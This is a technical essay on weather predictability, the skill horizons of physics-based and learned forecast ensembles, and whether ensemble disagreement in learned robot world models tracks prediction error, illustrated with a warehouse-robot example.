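In 1969 Lorenz found a reason why the limit might be permanent. The atmosphere contains motions of all sizes, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error takes six days to spread from storms to the weather pattern of a whole continent, three days to reach storms from motions of the next smaller size, a day and a half for the size below that, and so on. The total, 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ..., never exceeds twelve days, however small the motion where the error began. Better observations confine the first error to smaller motions, but each step down adds only half as much time to the forecast as the one before. For one version of his model, Lorenz calculated a limit of 16.8 days.

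This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lorenz's 1963 equations do not produce it because they have no small scales for errors to spread from.

All these estimates concern error in the starting state. Researchers usually obtain them by running one model twice from slightly different states and measuring how quickly the runs separate, which treats the model as perfect. A real forecast also has model error, because the model's predictions would be slightly wrong even if it started from a perfectly known state. In the warehouse, better sensors could correct a wrong guess about the load's weight, which is an error in the starting state, but not a simulated floor that is too slippery, which is an error in the model.

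### Better than what?

To decide when a forecast has become useless, forecasters compare it with climatology. For the temperature in Reading at noon on 15 November, climatology might be a hundred noon temperatures from around that date over the past twenty years. It needs no model, and it is as good for next month as for tomorrow. If $S$ is the forecast's average error score and $S_{\text{clim}}$ is climatology's, then

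$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\text{clim}}}.$$

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that only matches climatology, and negative for one that does worse.

A single forecast becomes less accurate than the long-term average quite early. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the weather around its long-term average, and $\rho$ the correlation between the forecast and what happens. If the forecast varies as much as real weather does, its mean squared error is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Predicting the long-term average every day gives an error of $\sigma^2$, so the forecast is worse than the average once $\rho$ drops below 0.5, even though a correlation of 0.4 still contains real information. Eventually $\rho$ approaches zero, and the forecast is no better than the weather of a random day, with twice the mean squared error of the average.

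An ensemble can make use of that remaining information, because its members can spread out as the forecast becomes less certain. To score it, forecasters need a measure that takes in the whole distribution. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\, dx.$$

Here $y$ is the observed value and $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $x$. The second term is 0 below the observed value and 1 at or above it, which is what a perfect forecast would give. Lower scores are better.

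Suppose the observed temperature is 2 degrees and an ensemble has two members, 1 and 3. Between 1 and 3, $F$ is 0.5, because one of the two members lies below. The perfect forecast is 0 up to the observation and 1 after it, so the gap is 0.5 on both sides. The squared gap, 0.25, times the width of 2 degrees gives a score of 0.5. If climatology consists of two past temperatures, −2 and 6, the gap is again 0.5, but over a width of 8 degrees, so the score is 2. The ensemble's skill is $1 - 0.5/2 = 0.75$.

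An ensemble that is confident and wrong also scores badly. Members at 5 and 7 are as close together as those at 1 and 3 were, but the gap is 1 between 2 and 5, which adds 3 points, and 0.5 between 5 and 7, which adds 0.5. The score is 3.5 and the skill is −0.75. For a forecast with only one member, the CRPS is the size of the error. A forecaster can't expect to improve the CRPS by stating probabilities other than the true ones. But an average over ordinary days may reveal little about rare disasters.

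### Measuring the skill horizon

Buizza and Leutbecher, both at ECMWF, used the CRPS to find the horizon of the centre's physics-based ensemble. They used 107 forecasts started on Mondays and Thursdays from July 2012 to July 2013. Each forecast had 51 members and ran 32 days ahead.

First they corrected the model's bias, its average error. For every start date they had 500 older forecasts from the same model, with five ensemble members for each of five weekly dates around the same time of year in each of the previous twenty years. For each place and lead time, they averaged the difference between these forecasts and the actual weather, then subtracted that bias from the new forecasts. For climatology they used 100 real sequences of past weather, each 32 days long and from the same part of the year.

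They then defined the skill horizon as the lead time at which the corrected ensemble's average CRPS is no longer significantly lower than climatology's, in a statistical test at the 99% level. They summarise the horizon for instantaneous values at single grid points as 16 to 23 days, although individual results in their tables run from 15.5 to 28. Some of their horizons, in days, are:

| Variable and region | One moment, local detail | One moment, smoothed over about 3,000 km | Eight-day average, local detail |
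|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, north | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| 850 hPa temperature, north | 23 | over 32 | over 28 |
| 850 hPa temperature, south | 16.5 | 23 | 25 |
| 850 hPa west–east wind, south | 15.5 | 19.5 | 20 |
| 200 hPa temperature, tropics | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.5 |

The hectopascal (hPa) values stand for altitudes, from about 1.5 km at 850 hPa to about 12 km at 200 hPa. The 500 hPa height is the altitude at which the pressure has fallen to 500 hPa, and it shows the large pattern of high and low pressure. "Over" means the ensemble was still better than climatology when the forecasts ended.

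Averaging over time helps because it removes day-to-day variation that nobody can predict that far ahead. Across variables and regions, each extra day of averaging lengthened the horizon by about half a day. Part of that gain arises because an eight-day average centred on day 20 also includes day 16. But Buizza and Leutbecher found that averaging the weather improved skill more than averaging the daily scores did. Averaging over space generally added less, and neither kind of averaging made much difference high in the tropical atmosphere.

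Correcting the bias lengthened the horizon for tropical temperature at 850 hPa from 12.5 days to 22, and for eight-day averages of the same temperature from 6.5 days to more than 28. Without the correction, averaging shortened the horizon, presumably because it removed the random errors and left the bias. Averaging a thousand simulated turns in the warehouse would likewise leave the error from the slippery floor, but subtracting a known bias might remove it. ECMWF could estimate its bias because it had twenty years of real weather to compare with its forecasts.

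### What a horizon belongs to

The measured horizon also depends on how many start dates are tested. When Buizza and Leutbecher used only 28 start dates spread over the year, the horizon for the northern 500 hPa height fell from 21 days to 18.5. The forecast's advantage is very small near the horizon, so it is harder to establish with a smaller sample. Buizza and Leutbecher concede that few users might be able to exploit such a small advantage.

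A common, stricter threshold is an anomaly correlation of 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from climatology. By this standard, Hassanzadeh and colleagues' learned weather model was skilful for 9.1 days at predicting the 500 hPa height. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 21 days because the two measure different things. The threshold explains only part of the gap, since the 9.1 days also came from a single forecast by a different model.

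How long a forecast stays useful also depends on the reference it is compared with. Buizza and Leutbecher also tested a single forecast, and for the northern 500 hPa height it beat its reference for 17 days. (They treat the agreement with Lorenz's 16.8 days as a coincidence.) But that reference was one randomly chosen sequence of past weather, which is much easier to beat than the long-term average. An outdated reference can also be too easy to beat. In a warming climate, a forecast that gets only the warming right could beat a reference based on the past twenty years at almost any lead time.

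A skill horizon therefore depends on the variable, scale, reference and threshold, not just the model. If the warehouse engineers say their simulator is good for 20 seconds, they need to add, for instance, that it predicts the load's position to within five centimetres more often than the average path of past turns does. For the rate of clipped shelves, they would need a different reference, such as the rate in their recordings, and would probably find a different horizon.

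### Learned weather models

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS, the centre's learned forecasting system, has errors 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based system for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For precipitation, this gives up to one extra day of lead time. The centre has since announced new versions of both systems, so the gap may have changed.

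For longer forecasts, *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that predicts 24 hours at a time instead of six, so it reaches the end of week six in 42 predictions instead of 168. The team trained it on runs of at most three of its own successive predictions, because longer runs did not improve its scores. They tested it on weekly averages from 2007 to 2011, years they had withheld from training. Over weeks two to six, it was about as skilful as the physics-based ensemble. In the tropics, it did better in week two but worse in weeks five and six for some variables, including temperature near the ground.

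Matching another model doesn't establish a skill horizon, because the other model may itself have stopped beating climatology. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) compares its learned model with climatology, using 200 past weather sequences for each start date. The model's skill faded smoothly towards zero over 40 days but stayed above that of two physics-based ensembles throughout. The team works for Salient, which sells forecasts.

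Researchers don't fully understand why learned models forecast so well, and the answer affects how far anyone can trust a horizon measured inside one. Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, has separate versions that predict 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version repeatedly on its own output. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. But the one-hour version made 48 predictions in that time, compared with about nine for the 24-hour version, so some of the loss may just be many small errors accumulating.

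Hassanzadeh and colleagues have another explanation. Daily snapshots don't capture the fast, small motions through which errors spread, so a model trained on them learns the average effect of those motions on the large pattern but not their rapid error growth. The team tested this on a simplified atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. They trained networks of the same design on data of varying completeness. The network trained on all the variables at the finest time step behaved most like the true system, including its butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on only the slow variables at the coarsest time step.

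Two runs of a typical learned weather model that start from almost identical states separate much more slowly than two runs of a detailed physics model. The same might happen in the warehouse simulator if its images are too coarse to show the load starting to slip. Measuring how long two runs take to disagree would then give a horizon that is too long, and only comparing the simulator with real turns would reveal the mistake.

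### Skill beyond 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind that predicts six hours at a time. Simulations with fuller physics than Lorenz's had already put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

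Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere at a past moment and measured the forecast's error against the actual weather of the following days. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change in each number of the starting state would change that error. They adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this many times, beginning with two days of weather and extending the period three days at a time.

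They did this for 732 start times in 2020, matching two weeks of weather each time. Ten days ahead, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in ordinary forecasts, and at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of the start times, they matched 32 days instead. The resulting forecasts of the 500 hPa height correlated significantly with the real weather up to 33 days ahead, with an anomaly correlation above 0.6 up to 27.5 days.

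This shows that there are starting states from which GraphCast follows the real large-scale weather for about a month, and that they differ from the standard estimate by no more than that estimate's typical error. But finding each state required data on the following weeks' weather, so forecasters can't use the method to make forecasts. Vonich and Hakim also tried adding the average correction to ordinary starting states, but this reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Similarly, an engineer who already knows that the load struck an upright at step 170 might find an initial sway that makes the simulator reproduce the collision, but that would not show that the simulator could have predicted it.

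It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more accurate starting states and how much from offsetting GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. If the adjustments had only brought the starting states closer to the truth, they should have helped both models to a similar degree, so many of them probably compensate for GraphCast's errors. The comparison is slightly biased against the adjustments, though, because Pangu-Weather starts from one moment where GraphCast uses two, takes in fewer variables, and needs the data on a finer grid.

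In a November follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, making a separate small correction to the network for each of 36 start dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting only the starting state and 80% from adjusting both. Because the two adjustments work about equally well, a good fit to later weather can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

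They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states alone dropped from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Requiring both to improve is a sensible way to filter out corrections that suit only one model, but it can't catch mistakes that the two models share, and both learned from the same record of past weather.

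Vonich and Hakim now say it is uncertain whether their 30-day result means the atmosphere itself is predictable for longer. Overfitting may not explain the whole result. The 732 forecasts adjusted to fit only two weeks of weather stayed more accurate than ordinary forecasts until nearly day 30, so the adjustments also improved forecasts of weather they had not been fitted to. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues' results suggest that this improvement could occur because errors grow too slowly in a learned model.

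### Realism lasts longer than skill

A forecast can still look realistic long after it has stopped predicting the weather accurately. FourCastNet 3, a learned model from NVIDIA, makes 240 predictions to reach day 60. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) checked its realism with the power spectrum, which measures how much of a map's variation comes from large features and how much from small ones. Many learned models produce blurrier maps as the lead time grows, and some build up fine-grained noise. FourCastNet 3's spectra still matched those of real weather at day 60, but the team reports predictive skill only for the medium range, up to about two weeks.

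The weather map of 10 February 1994 is realistic but worthless as a forecast for 10 February next year. A blurred map, however, may score well because the average of several possible storms has a smaller expected squared error than any one of them. Bonev and colleagues warn that blurring is therefore an easy way to improve the usual error measure.

Even the CRPS can miss a loss of realism if forecasters apply it to each place separately. They give the example of a perfect ensemble whose members are shuffled independently at every point on the map. Each map becomes nonsense, but the score stays the same. In the warehouse, such an ensemble could have the right distribution of positions for the robot and its load separately, but pair the robot from one run with the load from another. Whether the load hits the shelf depends on where both are in the same run.

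## Does ensemble spread reveal when a prediction has gone wrong?

A skill horizon is an average over many forecasts. Some fail by day three while others are still good on day twenty, so a forecaster also wants to know how far to trust today's forecast. The warehouse engineers likewise want to know how far to trust a single simulated turn that ends with the load against an upright.

Weather forecasters run an ensemble of forecasts and expect a prediction to be less reliable when the members are more spread out. This works well on average because forecasters can relate the size of the spread to errors they later observe. Ensembles of learned simulators in reinforcement learning are a weaker guide. Their spread is often larger where the error is larger, but it is usually far too small to reflect the size of the error, and in some tests it shrank while the error grew.

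### How a weather ensemble gets its spread

Besides varying the starting states, a weather centre may add random variations to its model's calculations, and learned models can do something similar. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness in two places to Aardvark Weather, a learned model that forecasts directly from raw observations. The first is the network that turns the observations into a starting state, which receives added noise. The second is the network that moves the weather forward one day at a time, which has a random 5% of its internal signals switched off at each step. Seven draws of the noise, each continued in seven different ways, give 49 ensemble members.

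Each member continues from its own last prediction, so the differences between members can build up over the run, as errors do.

### When spread should equal error

Suppose the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble, so that the real outcome and the $M$ members are independent draws from the same distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The real outcome then has variance $\sigma^2$ around the distribution's mean, and the average of the members has variance $\sigma^2/M$. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is the sum of these variances, $\sigma^2(M+1)/M$.

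The members' own spread is an estimate of $\sigma$. Over many forecasts, the error of the ensemble mean should therefore be $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}$ times the spread. Forecasters check this with the spread-skill ratio, given here as in Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*:

$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}} \times \frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error}}.$$

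A ratio below 1 means the members are too close together and the ensemble is overconfident, while a ratio above 1 means they are too far apart. For example, if an ensemble of five members has a typical spread of 1 degree and its mean is typically wrong by 3 degrees, the ratio is $\sqrt{6/5} \times 1/3$, or about 0.37. With that spread, the typical error should have been only 1.1 degrees.

Both quantities are averaged over many forecasts (as root mean squares), because even a perfect ensemble will sometimes miss by a lot. The same reasoning gives the expected ratio of a single member's error to the ensemble mean's error. A member and the real outcome each have variance $\sigma^2$, so a member's expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$, while that of the mean of nine members is $10\sigma^2/9$. The ratio of the errors is therefore $\sqrt{1.8}$, or 1.34. In *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced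 Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) measured this ratio for their learned model at day five and found it to be within 1% of 1.34.

Forecasters also draw a rank histogram. They sort the members of each forecast from lowest to highest and note where the real value falls among them. With five members there are six possible places, and if the real value behaves like another member, it lands in each place a sixth of the time. So it should fall outside the range of all five members in a third of the forecasts. If the two end places each get more than a sixth of the real values, the ensemble is too narrow. If the middle places do, the ensemble is too wide, and if only one end does, the forecasts are biased.

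### How well recent ensembles do

The table gives the spread-skill ratio by lead time for three learned ensembles and for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. McGibbon and colleagues trained ACE2.5-ERA5 to predict a day at a time, and also trained a version that predicts six hours at a time.

| Ensemble | Start | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark with added randomness, average of six variables | 0.60 | 1.03 | | 0.95 | 0.93 |
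| ECMWF physics-based, same average | | 1.24 | | just above 1 | just above 1 |
| ACE2.5-ERA5, all variables tested | | | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.97 to 1.00 | |
| ACE2.5-ERA5 with six-hour steps, 500 hPa height | | | 1.15 | 1.09 | |

These are good results, especially because the Aardvark ensemble achieves its ratio without correcting its spread afterwards. Its forecasts are still much less accurate than ECMWF's, so an ensemble can be well calibrated without being highly accurate.

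The learned ensembles do well partly because training adjusts their spread. Both teams trained their models on the CRPS, which depends on the spread as well as the error. Training on the CRPS doesn't guarantee calibration, though. Kossaifi and colleagues trained one architecture in three ways, and the CRPS version was the most overconfident over 15 days. They suspect that the pressure to reduce the error outweighs the pressure to keep the members apart. When McGibbon and colleagues left out a second training score, which compares the sizes of features on the map, the ratio dropped to about 0.9 by day 5 and as low as 0.75 by day 15.

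### A ratio of 1 isn't enough

If the real weather behaves like another member of the ensemble, the ratio of spread to error is 1, but a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the weather behaves that way. *Lost in Latent Space* (Rozet, Ohana and colleagues, 2025), a study of learned simulators of fluids, calls a ratio of 1 "a necessary but insufficient condition for a perfect forecast".

An ensemble whose members are random past years has a spread-to-error ratio of 1, because this year's weather is much like another draw from the same distribution. But its forecast contains nothing beyond climatology.

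An ensemble's average spread can match its average error even when its narrow forecasts are the least accurate. Suppose a large ensemble is wrong by 1 degree on half the days and by 3 degrees on the other half. If its spread is 3 degrees on the days with small errors and 1 degree on the days with large errors, the averages match and the ratio of spread to error is 1. To rule this out, forecasters have to compare spread and error separately for narrow and wide forecasts.

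Errors in two parts of a system can also offset each other. The Aardvark ensemble is too narrow at the start, with a ratio of 0.60, but the ratio is almost perfect a day later, when the second network's randomness supplies 87% of the variance. Almeida and colleagues show that some of this randomness makes up for uncertainty missing from the starting states. When they trained the second network on starting states without noise, it produced less spread on day one.

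An ensemble that is calibrated at one lead time also may not be calibrated at another. McGibbon and colleagues ran ACE2.5-ERA5 from 1940 to 2025 with observed sea temperatures, three times from slightly different starting conditions. The real global temperature for a year often fell well outside the range of the three runs, usually above it. So an ensemble whose ratio was within 4% of 1 over days three to fifteen was overconfident about differences between years. Like a skill horizon, a ratio applies only to the variable and range of lead times for which it was measured.

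### Disagreement as a penalty or a stop

In reinforcement learning, engineers usually build an ensemble by training several copies of a simulator on the same recordings, giving each copy different random starting weights and showing it the data in a different order. The copies should learn to predict the same thing where recordings are plentiful, but their predictions should differ where there is too little data to determine the answer. Disagreement among the copies should therefore mark the predictions that lack data. But this training does nothing to make the size of the disagreement match the size of the error.

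Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, list several methods that turn this signal into a decision. MOPO, a 2020 method by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, trains a policy from recordings alone. It lowers the simulated reward wherever the simulator's uncertainty $u$ is high:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward the simulator predicts for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL, another method from 2020, compares the ensemble members' predictions in pairs. If any two are too far apart, it ends the rollout in a state with a low reward.

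Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point per step, and five simulators disagree by 3 cm about where the load will be next. A penalty of 0.2 points per centimetre of disagreement reduces the reward for that step to 0.4 points. A rule that stops the rollout when disagreement exceeds 5 cm lets it continue. Both rules discourage the policy from exploiting mistakes in the simulator, such as a corner where the simulated load passes through a shelf.

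If ensemble disagreement is always five times too small, engineers can still use it for a penalty or a threshold by making the penalty five times larger or the threshold five times lower, as long as larger disagreement means larger error. To state that the load will be within 5 cm of the prediction at step 150, they also need the disagreement to match the size of the error at that step.

### A walking robot: the right order and the wrong size

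Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both properties on a simulator of a four-legged robot. The Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, predicts the robot's body-sensor readings 50 times a second. A follow-up, RWM-U, uses a five-member ensemble and subtracts the members' disagreement from the reward, as MOPO does. Singh rebuilt the simulator from the papers and also examined the trained version the team had released, using ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each.

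Over rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the prediction error, where 1 would mean an identical order. Part of any such correlation arises because error and disagreement both tend to grow with depth, so Singh compared the disagreement with a step counter. From eight steps onwards the disagreement ranked the errors better, which shows that it contained information about them beyond the effect of depth.

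The ensemble's spread was far too small. If errors follow a bell curve whose width matches the spread, 68% of them are smaller than one standard deviation. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% were. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 31 times larger over 100 steps, and 6.6 times larger even for a single step from a real state.

One cause is that RWM-U averages the five members' predictions after each step and gives every member that average as its next starting point. Their disagreement at step 100 therefore reflects only the latest step and leaves out the error accumulated over the previous 99. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions instead, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%.

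The members are also very much alike. They share one large network that summarises the robot's recent history, and each adds only a small network of its own, so 89% of a member's parameters are the same as every other member's. If the shared summary omits something, all five omit it. Singh also trained fully separate simulators, which came closer to 68% but still fell short:

| Ensemble, each member following its own predictions | Recorded runs tested | Errors within one standard deviation, over 100 steps |
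|---|---|---|
| Released version, five members | 20 | 33% |
| Rebuilt, five members sharing a network | 20 | 42% |
| Rebuilt, three fully separate members | 20 | 48% |
| Rebuilt, five fully separate members | 4 | 60% |

The last row rests on only four runs from two episodes, so it is much less certain than the others.

Each member also estimates how random the next state is, which could have supplied some of the missing width. RWM-U reports this estimate but doesn't use it, and Singh found that it had shrunk almost to zero. During training, the released code draws a random prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then penalises its squared distance from the true value $y$. On average, that penalty is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is always smallest at $\sigma=0$. Training therefore pushes $\sigma$ towards zero, however random the robot's movements are. The RWM-U team had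 taken the low values as a sign that the environment was nearly deterministic.

RWM-U doesn't present the disagreement as an error bar, and a penalty only has to reflect the error of the next step. But a single penalty weight can't correct a shortfall that grows from 6.6-fold at one step to 42-fold over 368 steps. Singh trained no policy, so nobody knows how much this harms a robot's performance in practice. The audit also covers only one robot walking on flat ground.

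The same audit supports training simulators on their own rollouts. Singh compared this with training on single steps, running each method five times and holding out two of the ten episodes each time. Over 368 steps (about seven seconds), the single-step simulators had 5.9 times the error of the rollout-trained ones, which had lower error on all ten episodes. The gap is so large partly because the single-step simulator was no longer predicting usefully. On one pair of held-out episodes, its scaled error was 3.8, while always predicting the average state gave 0.94. The rollout-trained simulator's error was 0.54, so it still had some skill.

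### When disagreement fades in a long rollout

The quadruped's simulator predicts body measurements directly. Many others compress each camera image into a short code and predict the next code. Disagreement can behave quite differently in these simulators. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the simulator in Dreamer, a popular method of this kind, on four simulated robot tasks. They added a decoder to read body positions out of the code and an ensemble of five networks to measure disagreement. Then they ran 50-step rollouts and replayed the chosen actions in the physics engine to get the true positions.

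The physical error kept growing in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement among the ensemble's models stayed low when rollouts began from familiar states, and when they began from unfamiliar ones it started high but quickly fell to the same low level. Some of that fall is to be expected, because the team had picked the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement. But that selection can't explain why disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states as the predictions got worse.

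Berger and colleagues suggest that the simulated codes drift towards situations that were common in training, where all five networks agree. They describe this drift as an observation, based on plots of a few rollouts. In the warehouse, a robot that enters a corner at an odd angle might, in simulation, slide back into ordinary driving after a second or two. The networks would then agree on each step of an ordinary turn that the real robot was not making. The Dreamer simulators also predicted higher rewards than the physics engine gave, which is dangerous in a safety test because it could hide failures.

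Ensemble spread can also fail to track error when the actions are unfamiliar. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five simulators of a running robot over five steps. All five used the same image network, which training left unchanged. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, the simulators' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted code. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. A new steering policy's actions fall somewhere between these two cases, and the engineers can't tell in advance where.

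Even a correct ranking of errors in the code may be a poor guide to errors in the quantity that matters. In another type of simulator, Vakalis compared the predicted and real effects of changing an action. The predicted change in the code as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction. But the part representing the robot's speed pointed almost at right angles to the real change and was about twice as large, so these simulators predicted an action's effect on speed less accurately than assuming no effect would.

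### A slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak directly compared ensemble disagreement with physical error. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block around a table. They trained three copies of DINO-WM, a simulator that predicts image codes. They also trained a separate network to read the block's position from a code. Each prediction covers five steps of the physics engine.

For predictions one step ahead, disagreement among the ensemble members had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's position. When the simulator ran on its own output, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Disagreement kept rising throughout, unlike in Berger and colleagues' study, where it faded. But it rose in both good and bad rollouts, and across all steps, the step number alone ranked the errors just as well. When the pusher made movements unlike those in the training data, the error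 at step ten was 2.6 times larger, but disagreement was only a fifth higher.

They then changed the world partway through 200 runs and compared each with an otherwise identical run in which nothing changed. The simulator predicted only one step ahead from the last three real images, because a simulator running on its own output never receives any sign of the change.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
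|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| Friction increases | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove to the block | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |
| Lighting changes, physics does not | unchanged | 1.13 times |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became far worse and the simulators agreed more closely. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. The lighting change, which was harmless, raised disagreement more than any other change.

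To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older images with copies of the newest one, which removed all information about the block's motion. The predictions hardly changed, even on the slippery floor. All three simulators had learned to ignore the block's motion. In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, and the friction never varied, so the current image and the action were almost enough to predict the next image. Yet a simple classifier could often tell from the same image codes that the floor had become slippery, so the information was available.

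This experiment covers one simple task, and the three simulators were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original DINO-WM. But the original model was equally insensitive to the block's motion, so the shorter training doesn't explain that insensitivity.

### Why models can agree and be wrong

Disagreement can reveal only the part of the error that differs between members. Suppose all the recordings from the warehouse come from dry days, and the engineers test a turn on a wet floor. Five simulators all predict a dry turn. On average they put the load 10 cm too far from the shelf, with a spread of about 1 cm, which gives a spread-skill ratio of 0.11. Fifty simulators would give the same spread and the same error.

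Different starting weights don't help detect such an error, because they only change how each copy fills the gaps in what it has learned. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble, for example one with different image networks, wouldn't have detected the slippery floor either if every member ignored the block's motion. They haven't tested this. They think the simulator itself has to change so that it can infer the friction from how objects responded to earlier actions.

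Training on several levels of friction would probably fix this case. But the next warehouse might differ in the weight of the bins or the wear on the wheels, and training doesn't push a simulator to learn the effect of anything that never varied in its data. Before relying on disagreement to detect a hazard, engineers can at least check whether the simulator's predictions depend on the inputs that would reveal that hazard, as in the experiment with copied images.

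### Correcting the spread at each depth

If the ensemble's spread ranks errors well but is too small, engineers can rescale it. They make real runs alongside simulated ones, measure how many times too small the spread is at each depth, and multiply it by that factor. Singh did this for the released quadruped ensemble, setting the factors on nine episodes and testing them on the tenth, then repeating until each episode had been the test. After rescaling, close to 68% of errors fell within one standard deviation at every depth tested.

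Even after the rescaling, 16% of errors over 100 steps exceeded two standard deviations, about three times the 5% a bell curve would give. A collision is more likely to come from one of these large errors than from a typical one. The rescaling was also less reliable for the rebuilt simulators on unseen episodes. It worked on average, with 67% of errors within one standard deviation over 100 steps, but in most individual tests it missed the target by too much.

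Conformal prediction makes this kind of correction more rigorous without assuming a bell curve. Suppose the engineers have 99 real turns with matching simulated ones. For each turn, they divide the error at step 150 by the spread at that step, then sort the 99 results. If the 95th smallest is 12, they predict that at step 150 of the next turn the load will be within 12 spreads of its simulated position, so a wider spread gives a wider interval. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the interval contains the real position at least 95% of the time.

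The guarantee holds only if the new turn is exchangeable with the 99, meaning it could equally well have been any one of them. The 150 steps within a turn don't count as separate cases, because they depend on each other. Singh notes that even an interval accurate to within ten percentage points needs at least nine independent episodes. Turns driven by the old steering policy also don't count if the test is about the new one.

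A 95% interval can also have the right coverage and still miss every failure. Outcomes should fall outside it on about five turns in a hundred, and the robot clips a shelf on about three, so all three clips could be among those five.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

In the pushing experiments, the difference between the simulator's last prediction and the image that then arrived did respond to changes in the physics. It doubled on the slippery floor and flagged 85% of the runs with a shove, while ensemble disagreement flagged 6%. Khan and Šiljak cite Cao and Bansal, who apply conformal methods to this observed error because disagreement can stay small while predictions go wrong.

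However, the observed error comes too late for a simulated test. A 200-step rollout has no real images to compare with, and the engineers want its result before they let the robot make the turn. Once the robot is at work, they could run the simulator alongside it and compare each prediction with the next camera image. If the errors suddenly doubled, something in the warehouse would have changed, and earlier test results might no longer apply.

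To correct disagreement without needing real outcomes, Vakalis combined it with a measure of how far a state is from the training data. This ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone for the simulators it was designed on, but slightly worse for two other types of simulator (0.756 against 0.776, and 0.388 against 0.417). Disagreement remained informative in both, so the poor results with random actions don't hold for every simulator.

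### Stopping a rollout when the members disagree

There is a good argument for ending a rollout when ensemble disagreement passes a threshold, instead of at a fixed depth. The rollout could then run for the full 200 steps in an open aisle and stop early near a shelf. A 2024 method by Bernd Frauenknecht and colleagues adapts rollout length to the model's uncertainty.

The case for using ensemble spread to detect errors is strongest for simulators that predict body measurements. Over 100 steps, disagreement in the quadruped's ensemble ranked the prediction errors well. In Berger and colleagues' example of a simulated running robot, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable and disagreement rose with it, so a threshold on disagreement would have caught the problem. In the Dreamer simulators, a threshold could stop a rollout only in the first few steps, before disagreement fell back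 to its usual level. Adding up disagreement over the whole run would avoid this, since the total can't fall. But where disagreement is nearly constant, the total mostly reflects the number of steps.

The formula for spread seems to matter less. In the pushing task, ranking rollouts by the largest difference between any two ensemble members (the kind of measure MOReL uses) gave almost the same order as ranking them by standard deviation.

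Stopping turns early also makes the simulated failure rate uncertain. Suppose the engineers simulate 1,000 turns, the threshold stops 100 of them, and the load clips a shelf in 9 of the other 900. The failure rate among the completed turns is 1%, but the stopped turns were the hardest to predict and may well include the most dangerous. The rate across all 1,000 turns is 0.9% if none of the stopped turns would have ended in a clip, and 10.9% if all of them would have. MOReL in effect treats every stopped rollout as a failure by giving it a bad reward. For a safety test, the engineers could report this range, then make some of the stopped turns with the real robot to find out which end is closer.

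## How are weather forecasts checked, and does the checking work for rare disasters?

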